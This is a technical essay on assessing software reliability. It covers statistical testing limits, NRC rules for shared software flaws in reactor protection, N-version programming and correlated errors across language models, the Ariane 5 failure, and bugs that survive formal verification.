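Between the 40th and the 120th failure, the mean time to failure tripled, while the total running time rose almost ninefold. Early testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less.

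A 1984 study by E. N. Adams examined faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of running, while around 1% or fewer would each appear about every 19 months. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the study's table.

The rare faults hardly affect reliability. In the first of the nine products, the 5,000-year class contains 34% of the faults but, by the table's rates, causes less than 1% of the failures. The two most frequent classes contain under 2% of the faults and cause about two thirds of the failures. A count of known bugs is therefore a poor guide to how often a program fails. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) calculates that removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year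 fault prevents 0.2.

A repair can also make a program less reliable. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or that occasional bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that this assumption is unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can cause. A program that failed once in ten years could fail every day after a careless correction, and no one could predict this from its earlier record. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the last repair.

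### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a program has a probability p of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

For 95% confidence, testers choose the number of trials n so that a program with failure probability p would pass them all only 5% of the time. That requires e^(−np) = 0.05, or np = ln 20, so they need about 3/p trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6/p.

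Testers therefore need 3,000 successful trials to show with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is no more than one in 1,000 demands, or 4,600 for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7/p trials in total for 95% confidence if they leave the program unchanged, but must start again from zero if they repair it.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that is based on the same rule. For SIL 4, the strictest level, the table calls for 300,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence. For systems in continuous use, it calls for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

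This 95% means that a program at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the program meets its limit. To get that probability, an assessor has to state what they believed before the test and update that belief with the result. This is called Bayesian inference.

Littlewood and Strigini do this for an observer with no idea of the failure rate, whom they represent by treating all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's belief about the rate λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become unlikely. For any particular rate, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

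P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer would have to see 10⁹ failure-free hours before the program had an even chance of completing another 10⁹.

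Littlewood and Strigini admit that this kind of ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers normally know something about how a program was developed. So they ask what an observer would have to believe to give a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after testing it for only 1,000. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from sources other than the test.

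Treating all failure rates as equally plausible also gives no weight to the program being fault-free. Evidence that it is fault-free has to come mainly from how engineers built and checked it, because a short test can't distinguish a fault-free program from one that fails once every million hours.

### When the inputs or the program change

The 3/p rule requires testers to draw their inputs in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a program fails on just one kind of input, which makes up one in a million test inputs. A run of 300,000 tests will probably miss it, and the testers will claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. The claim is correct, since the true figure is 10⁻⁶. Then a customer installs the program in a place where that kind of input makes up one in 1,000. The failure probability there is 10⁻³, a hundred times the limit the testers claimed.

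Nagel and colleagues reran two of the six programs with a different distribution of inputs and found that it affected performance. Language models are also sensitive to the mix of inputs. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 13% wrong answers, while a user with the reverse proportions would get about 41%.

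Testers can try difficult inputs more often than they occur in use if they correct for this in the calculation, but to do so they have to know how often each kind occurs. For a language model, they also need to know how people phrase their questions. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of one small, older model by up to 76 percentage points.

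The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers collect 2,000 correct answers from 100 conversations, and the way each conversation starts determines whether its answers are all right or all wrong. The testers have run only 100 independent trials, so they can claim a failure probability below 3%, not the 0.15% that 2,000 independent trials would support.

The rule also requires that the program stay unchanged. If a developer releases a new version every week, one machine accumulates 168 hours on each version, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 56 hours. A fleet of 10,000 machines would support a limit of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, still nearly 2,000 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic condition. To carry evidence over from one version to the next, the developer has to show that the change could not have affected the behaviour in question. For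 a language model service, Zhao counts the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieves and the filters on its output as part of the version, so the service's behaviour can change even if the model does not.

### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject these calculations. Daniels and Tudor, who work in safety-critical software, argue that code doesn't corrode or fatigue as metal does, so software reliability is either one or zero. They accept that each run of a program succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is usually the same on every run.

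One example is a program that adds one to a counter on each run and gives a wrong answer when the counter wraps around after 65,535. It passes 65,535 tests in a row and is certain to fail the next one. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails the next day. Just before that failure, the 3/p rule would have supported a failure rate below one in 11,000 hours.

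Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the conditions of the method. Every valid trial must start from the same state, so testers must reset the counter each time. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and the test could not have included any date after it ended. The rule does not apply to inputs that nobody sampled, so the test supports no conclusion about 29 February.

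Uncertainty about inputs gives even a deterministic program a probability of failure, which answers the broader objection that such a program cannot have one. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) compare the program to a die. The laws of motion determine which face lands upwards, but gamblers still need probabilities because they don't know the die's exact speed and spin.

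Ladkin is right about the logic, but Daniels and Tudor have a strong practical point, because engineers often don't know all of a program's inputs. Ladkin himself describes a trial in the North Sea where a ship's radar stopped working when experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signal. The manufacturer said the radar did not use satellite navigation, but one small component turned out to use the signal for timing, which no test with the signal on could have revealed, however long it ran.

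They also disagree about whether running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin thinks the two are much the same if each run is a separate trial from a fresh start. But if a program accumulates data as it runs, a flaw that appears only after two hours will never show up in one-hour tests. Butler and Finelli's figure of 114 years for 10,000 copies therefore depends on the assumption that a system is no more likely to fail late in its life than early. That assumption would be hard to defend for an AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next.

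Ladkin accepts that statistical modelling becomes difficult if the inputs that trigger a hidden function do not arrive at random. An attacker who knows of a flaw can supply the triggering input at will, and a failure rate measured in ordinary use will not predict how often that happens.

Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on better requirements and on mathematical proof that a program meets them. They also say that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, no airliner was lost because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. But that is a statistical argument too, because it uses the past record of a development method to predict how future programs will perform. It also leaves out accidents like those of the 737 MAX, where the requirements were wrong.

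Refusing to use operating records can mean replacing software that has a long record with new software that has none. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software-related failure. Their software predates IEC 61508, so the company would nominally have to rewrite it according to the standard before using the sensors in a new safety system.

### Faster tests, and the problem of checking the answers

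In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument some twenty years after writing it. They still held that for some systems, no credible evidence gathered before use could support the required reliability. Other writers had quoted them as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They replied that they had set no such limit, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

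They were also unhappy with how others had used their work. Some engineers cited it to defend certifying software without any number, arguing that nobody could demonstrate one. But they argued that whether one set of development practices leads to fewer accidents than another is also a question about probabilities, and that the industry had collected little evidence to answer it. For instance, nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, including the claim that a program has no flaws.

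Testing had become cheaper. Engineers could now run programs on emulators, software copies of the target computer, and simulate far more operation than before. If 1,000 emulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete the 3 × 10⁹ hours needed for an aviation-style limit in about three and a half years. That would be expensive, but one computer running in real time would need about 340,000 years. The simulated inputs would still have to include rare events in the right proportions, even events that nobody had thought of.

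With so many tests, the main weakness is the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. If it misses half of all failures, testers need twice as many trials to support the same claim. If it contains the same mistake as the program, it will accept the resulting wrong answers however many tests are run. Boeing's experimenters could compare each new program with one already in use, but a language model's answers often have no such reference, so people or other models have to judge them. According to Zhao, human judges disagree with one another, and model judges can favour longer answers or their own.

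## Nuclear reactor protection: when a shared software flaw may be left out

Aviation regulators accept rigorous development in place of a failure probability for design flaws, but American nuclear regulators do not consider it enough for the systems that shut down a reactor. They assume that good engineers may still have left a flaw in the software, and they ask what would happen to the plant if that flaw disabled every copy at once.

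A reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure and temperature with set limits, and shuts the reactor down when one passes its limit. A typical design has four identical channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and shuts the reactor down when any two signal a shutdown. The system therefore fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the others, the system fails on about four demands in a billion. There are four possible sets of three channels, and the probability that all three in a given set fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³.

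Four channels protect well against breakage, because a dead sensor in one leaves the other three working. They don't protect against a flaw in their shared software, because all four copies receive nearly the same readings and go wrong in the same way. If one demand in 100,000 triggers the flaw, the system's failure rate is 2,500 times the rate calculated for breakage alone.

### Grounds for leaving the flaw out

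In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures that could affect several redundant parts at once. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out its approach to digital systems in Branch Technical Position 7-19, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Revision 9, 2024). This document is for the staff who review applications. It is not a regulation, so an applicant may propose another way to comply with the rules.

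The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a shared software failure is, though engineers can work out its effects. An applicant may still drop a possible shared flaw from further consideration on one or more of four grounds.

| Ground | What the applicant must show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity inside the system | Each of the differing portions can perform the safety function alone. They are not open to the same flaws, and share no resource or engineering tool whose failure could defeat them | Any system |
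| Testing | The output is right for every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of mode | Any system simple enough to test this way |
| Another approach | Which flaws it addresses, how it prevents or limits their effects, and how the applicant will demonstrate that it works | Any system |
| Qualitative assessment | Design features, good development and operating experience make the failure much less likely than those already in the plant's safety analysis | Only systems of lower or lowest safety significance |

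The shutdown system has high safety significance. The chiller that cools the control room has less, because operators have other ways to cope without it. A flaw in the chiller's software can therefore be left out of further analysis if the software was developed well and has a clean service record, but that evidence is not enough for the shutdown system. The NRC also skips the detailed assessment for equipment of the lowest significance if the equipment is not connected to anything more important and an analysis shows that its failure would do no serious harm.

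The NRC sets no limit on the size of a device that can qualify through testing. A device is simple enough if the applicant can test it completely on a system that accurately represents the one to be installed. The tests may leave out unused inputs if the system can force them to a safe state. For analogue inputs, the tests must cover every combination of readings within, above and below the range.

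The requirement for complete testing rules out most software. A device with eight on-off inputs and no memory has only 256 input combinations. If its output also depends on the three previous sets of inputs, there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, sequences to test. Three sensor readings with 4,096 possible values each give 69 billion combinations, which would take about two years to test at 1,000 tests a second. The NRC expects complete testing to be possible only for a few "relatively simple designs". The previous version of its guidance, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2021), used the phrase "very simple designs" instead.

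Even complete testing only checks software against its requirements, so it can miss mistakes in the requirements themselves. The NRC relies on careful development and analysis to correct "many" of those mistakes. Testing is therefore a weaker reason to leave a shared flaw out of the analysis when the flaw comes from the requirements than when it comes from the code.

Diversity can mean different sensors, algorithms, logic or technologies. Nobody has a trusted measure of how much diversity is enough. A 2010 NRC report offers a way to score it, but the agency warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only basis for a claim.

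A watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software is an example of another approach. If the program stops sending its regular signal, the timer puts the equipment into its safe state. The timer deals with a program that freezes, but not with one that keeps running and gives the wrong answer. Formal proof is not a named method, so an applicant would presumably have to argue for it as another approach.

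### What the plant needs otherwise

If none of these grounds holds, the applicant has to show that the plant can cope with the flaw or that the flaw adds little risk. One way is to provide a second means of protection that the same flaw is unlikely to affect. This can be an existing system, a new one or an operator using manual controls, and it may perform a different function from the one that failed. It need not be safety-grade if it can work reliably under the accident conditions. An applicant that relies on operators has to show that they can act reliably and in time. Their controls should connect downstream of the suspect computers.

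Another way is to calculate what would happen if the flaw took effect during each event in the plant's accident analysis. For events that engineers expect during the plant's life, any radiation release must not exceed 10% of the dose guideline, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the cooling circuit and the containment building must both stay intact. Analysts may use realistic assumptions here instead of the pessimistic ones normal in accident analysis.

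In 2023 the commissioners also approved the use of risk calculations. In the simplest version, the analyst compares a plant in which the shared failure never happens with one in which its probability is 1. The second case assumes both that the flaw is certain to be present and that it always causes the failure when the plant needs the system. The NRC treats the failure as not significant if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 10⁻⁷ per year to that of a large early release of radiation.

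Suppose a plant needs an automatic function once in 10,000 years, and a separate backup fails one time in 200. If the function always fails, the frequency of core damage rises by 10⁻⁴ × 1/200 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the limit. If the plant needs the function once a year, the increase with the same backup is 5 × 10⁻³ per year, 5,000 times the limit. A shared flaw in a frequently needed function can therefore meet the limit only if the backup is extremely reliable.

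If the failure is not significant, ordinary design and checking are enough. Otherwise the applicant must justify its countermeasures in proportion to the risk, or install a diverse means of protection. For the most important safety functions, the control room also needs displays and manual controls that the flaw is unlikely to affect, unless the plant achieves the same level of safety in another way.

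Applicants must consider unwanted actions as well as missing ones. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while the displays show a full start. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this than a complete failure to start.

### The industry's objections

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, was the only organisation to comment on the draft. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* sets out the institute's objections and the NRC staff's answers.

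The institute objected to the assumed probability of 1. Plant risk studies already contain pessimistic assumptions, for example about fires, and the institute argued that adding another could distort the results. It wanted analysts to be allowed to use justified best estimates. The staff replied that there was too little experience to be confident in any such estimate. They would accept a cautious value below 1 with technical justification, and might consider best estimates if future experience supported them.

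The draft also required independent confirmation that a hazard analysis supporting an alternative approach was "correct and complete". The institute objected that even conventional accident analysis does not cover every possible event. The staff answered that plants need diversity because nobody can ensure that a design is free of shared flaws, so an applicant who wants less diversity must justify their confidence in the design. The final version drops the independent confirmation and calls for an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete". The staff also added the watchdog timer at the institute's suggestion, but refused to limit the guidance to safety-related systems.

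The institute is right that a failure probability of 1 is not an estimate. A plant that treats it as one may spend money guarding against an improbable software failure when the same money would have prevented more harm elsewhere. But assuming that the software fails is a useful way to work out the consequences, and the result does not depend on how good the programmers were.

### Where a number for shared failure comes from

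For hardware, analysts can use a beta factor, which is the fraction of a part's failures that they assume will affect all similar parts at once. If each of three channels fails on one demand in 1,000 and beta is 5%, the probability that a common cause disables all three on a given demand is 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels failed independently, the probability of all three failing together would be only 10⁻⁹.

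*Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Rolland and Schneider, 2022) describes a pilot study that an association of reactor owners carried out with help from Southern Nuclear, a plant operator. The study modelled a digital sequencer that had replaced an analogue one. When a plant loses outside power, the sequencer starts a diesel generator and connects the safety equipment in stages to avoid overloading the generator. Each train of the system has three processing units, whose outputs are combined by voting.

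The team used beta factors for shared hardware failures and found them too pessimistic for such a redundant system, because a beta-factor model treats every common cause as disabling every train. The team plans to try a model in which a common cause may disable only some of the parts.

In the risk model, the team represented software failure as a single event that disables the whole sequencer. It based the event's probability on the sequencer's safety integrity level under IEC 61508. Rolland and Schneider do not publish that probability, but they report that shared software failure was one of the main contributors to the sequencer's share of the plant's core damage frequency.

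IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for each safety integrity level instead of calculating a probability for design flaws. The pilot derives a probability from the level, which is correct only if the methods achieve the level's target. Rolland and Schneider call their treatment conservative. Their assumption that one error disables everything is conservative, but the probability they give that error may still be too low.

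A better figure would be hard to get from service records, because they may list software errors as hardware failures. A technician who replaces a card that seems faulty also restarts the system, and the restart alone may clear a software error.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis*, propose calculating the number from bugs found in testing. They sort the bugs into types and use a reliability growth model to predict how many of each type remain. To estimate the effects of each type, they studied 402 bug reports from five open-source projects: three databases, a small operating system and a driving assistant. For instance, they estimate that under the worst conditions, an error in assigning a value has a 66.7% chance of causing an action when none is needed. It is not known whether bugs in databases behave like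 bugs in reactor protection. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that safety-critical software often produces too few failures for growth models to give meaningful predictions.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy for identical programs failing together is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the programs vote on the output. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million. They calculate that the chance of two or more failing together within an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if failures are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

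*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing its own set of 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. The experimenters compared its 241 results for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

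Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

Some coincidences would happen by chance. If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The chance P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. Two or more therefore fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, the expected number of shared failures in a million inputs is about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

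For example, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 97 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.03, but the two programs failed together 94 times.

About half of the 45 faults the experimenters found involved more than one program. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of the second program's failures coincided with failures of the first. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

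Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers, a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They add that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated algorithms, which left less room for diversity. A NASA study, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence for 20 programs developed by a method close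 to UCLA's.

The critics were right that students and short programs differ from industrial projects, but they had no data showing that professionals make fewer shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. In their data, an average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and an average group of three on about 0.004%, so voting made failure about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. A designer who multiplied the probabilities would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

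### Whether separately trained models fail separately

AI developers can use the same remedy by asking several models and taking the majority answer. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models, too, often make the same mistakes as each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both get wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although their makers had stated no direct relationship between them. These two models were both wrong on about 22% of all questions. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so using better models may not make their votes more independent.

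*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority vote would be right on 99.6% of questions.

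Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that reflects both shared failure and agreement on the wrong answer. Among the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Two reactor shutdown channels that are wrong at the same moment always give the same wrong answer, because each can only call for a shutdown or not.

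A protection system could also act when any one model raises the alarm. It would then miss a danger only if every model failed, but it would raise more false alarms. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, and the best model was wrong on 9.5%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about six questions in a million, even if each of the other 14 had been wrong half the time. Faulty questions may explain part of the gap, but they would have to account for nearly all of the 1.6% for the remaining errors to be consistent with independence.

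A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models failed on six questions. The shared wrong answers were also stable when the models answered repeatedly, so a user could not have detected them by checking a model's consistency. The sample is too small to establish how strongly errors are shared between the two companies' models.

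These tests used exam questions and general-purpose language models, not small networks trained to read plant sensors, so they cannot be used to estimate a beta factor for a reactor. They do show that coming from different developers is poor evidence that two models fail independently, and that an engineer would have to measure joint failures on the actual task.

### A learned component under the same rules

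The NRC's criteria do not mention AI, but their broad definition of software would seem to cover a learned component. A very small frozen model might qualify through testing. If the model had three sensor inputs of 4,096 levels each and no memory, a computer running a million cases a second could try all 69 billion combinations in 19 hours. The applicant would also need to know the right output for every case, and engineers who had a rule for working that out could usually install the rule instead of the model.

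Complete testing is impossible for larger inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. Testing every input sequence is even less feasible for a language model that acts on text and remembers earlier steps.

Two channels that both use learned models would be hard to qualify as diverse. Even with different architectures, models trained on the same data could both fail in a situation missing from that data. It would be easier to justify pairing a learned channel with a conventional one that has separate sensors and simple fixed logic. The conventional channel would have to be able to perform the safety function alone, so the plant's safety would not depend on the model being right.

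A watchdog could catch a model that stops responding, but not one whose output indicates with high confidence that the reactor is normal during an accident. Other alternative approaches would require the applicant to give a sufficiently complete account of how the model can fail, which is hard when nobody has examined its behaviour in novel conditions. The qualitative route is available for less important equipment, but operating experience becomes weaker evidence each time the maker retrains the model.

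When these grounds fail, the NRC's fallback still works. An engineer can assume that the learned component fails whenever the plant needs it, consider what happens if it acts when it shouldn't, and check that the rest of the plant can handle either case. The engineer doesn't have to estimate how often the model meets a novel condition, but does need a backup that doesn't share the model's flaws and a complete list of what the component can do to the plant. Engineers can write that list for a channel whose only output is a shutdown signal, but it would be much harder to write one for an AI agent that can write and run its own commands.

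## Ariane 5 and formally proved software: what verification leaves in

Identical channels protect a reactor against broken parts, but not against a flaw in the program they share. The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, carried two identical navigation units, and a flaw in their shared software stopped both. The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the loss from telemetry, simulations and the memory of the two navigation units, both recovered near the launch pad.

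### A number too large for its format

Each unit measured the rocket's angles and movements and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. One unit was active and the other ran on standby. If the active unit reported a failure, the main computer would switch to the standby unit.

The units and their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On early Ariane models, this let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

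The alignment code calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed the limit in the standby unit, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down. The active unit failed the same way about 0.05 seconds later and then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

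Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could make a conversion fail, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal velocity, one of the three, on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this assumption against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

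The supplier therefore tested the units thoroughly, but never on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they were considered already qualified. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the flaw. No number of Ariane 4 flights could have exposed it, because the value that triggered it could not occur on that rocket's trajectory.

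### Whether to presume that software is correct

The units shut down because their specification required it after any software error. Shutting down makes sense if a part has broken, since the other unit is probably healthy. The board traced the rule to a culture of providing only for random hardware failures, and to the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". It favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that engineers consider software failures when they list a rocket's critical components.

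The board's presumption would have helped with the backup, because anyone who assumes that a software error is possible, as American nuclear regulators do, soon notices that a backup running the same software will make the same error at the same time. It would have helped less with the conversion. The engineers had analysed the risky conversions one by one, and several levels of contractor had agreed to the result. Their method was reasonable, but it relied on a wrong assumption about how the rocket would fly.

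Sending best estimates after an error is also not always safer than stopping. It suits a rocket, which can't pause in mid-air, and on this flight the error affected only a calculation that the flight didn't need. But a blade guard that detects an error in its own software should stop the blade.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A typical proof shows that for every input that satisfies condition P, the output satisfies condition Q. Engineers usually have another program check each step, because such proofs are too long for people to check reliably.

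A proof covers inputs that nobody could test one by one. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compressor, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original file.

That theorem alone doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so two programs that just copied their input would satisfy it. A proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and only under the conditions they assumed. An engineer could have validly proved that Ariane's conversion never fails as long as horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range. Ariane 5 would still have broken up, because its velocity exceeded that range.

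The proof also concerns a mathematical model of the program. The running system will behave as proved only if the compiler translates the code correctly and the hardware, operating system and libraries work as the model describes. The unproved code that connects the program to the network and the disk must also work as described, and the proof checker must not accept false proofs.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

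Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for places where such assumptions fail. They examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Proved protocol |
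|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers expected a client's request to arrive in one piece, so a request that arrived in two crashed the server. Chapar's developers used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

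The bugs in the tools were more worrying, because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. When IronFleet's automatic prover crashed, the build tool read only the first line of the result, which listed no errors, and reported success. It would therefore pass any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. The copy of the prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because its libraries were incompatible.

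The zero in the last column is good evidence that proof prevents bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for such bugs during a study that took more than eight months. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users. Their explanation is that a proved component fails only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it.

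*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. The researchers generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose main translation steps have a machine-checked proof. CompCert had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. Two more came from an incomplete description of the target processor, which let CompCert write a number too large for a 16-bit field. The assembler, a separate tool, caught the oversized number.

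The researchers found many bugs in the other compilers' optimising stages, but none in CompCert's in about six years of computing time. After they reported bugs elsewhere in CompCert, its developer extended the proof to some of the affected code.

### Proofs written by AI

Extending a proof used to take a great deal of expert labour, but AI agents now do much of that work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that agents wrote and proved, in which the prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. The proofs were correct, but some defects remained because nobody had specified the properties they violated. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a function that derived encryption keys put elements in the wrong order but passed every check.

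Tests of lean-zip gave much the same result as the older studies. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how an AI agent ran the compressor on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the compressor's own code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which had no proof. The other was in the supporting code of Lean, the programming language and proof checker used for lean-zip. That code added 24 to the requested size of a block of memory. When the request was near the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to a very small number, and the program then wrote far more data than it had reserved space for.

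Specifications also contain bugs. Cryspen, which develops a partly verified cryptographic library, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three in response, two of them in the mathematical specification of an encryption method. Symbolic Software was openly quarrelling with Cryspen, so it had a motive to look hard. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents build proved checkers, reports that reviewers found real defects in the specifications, including some in published standards.

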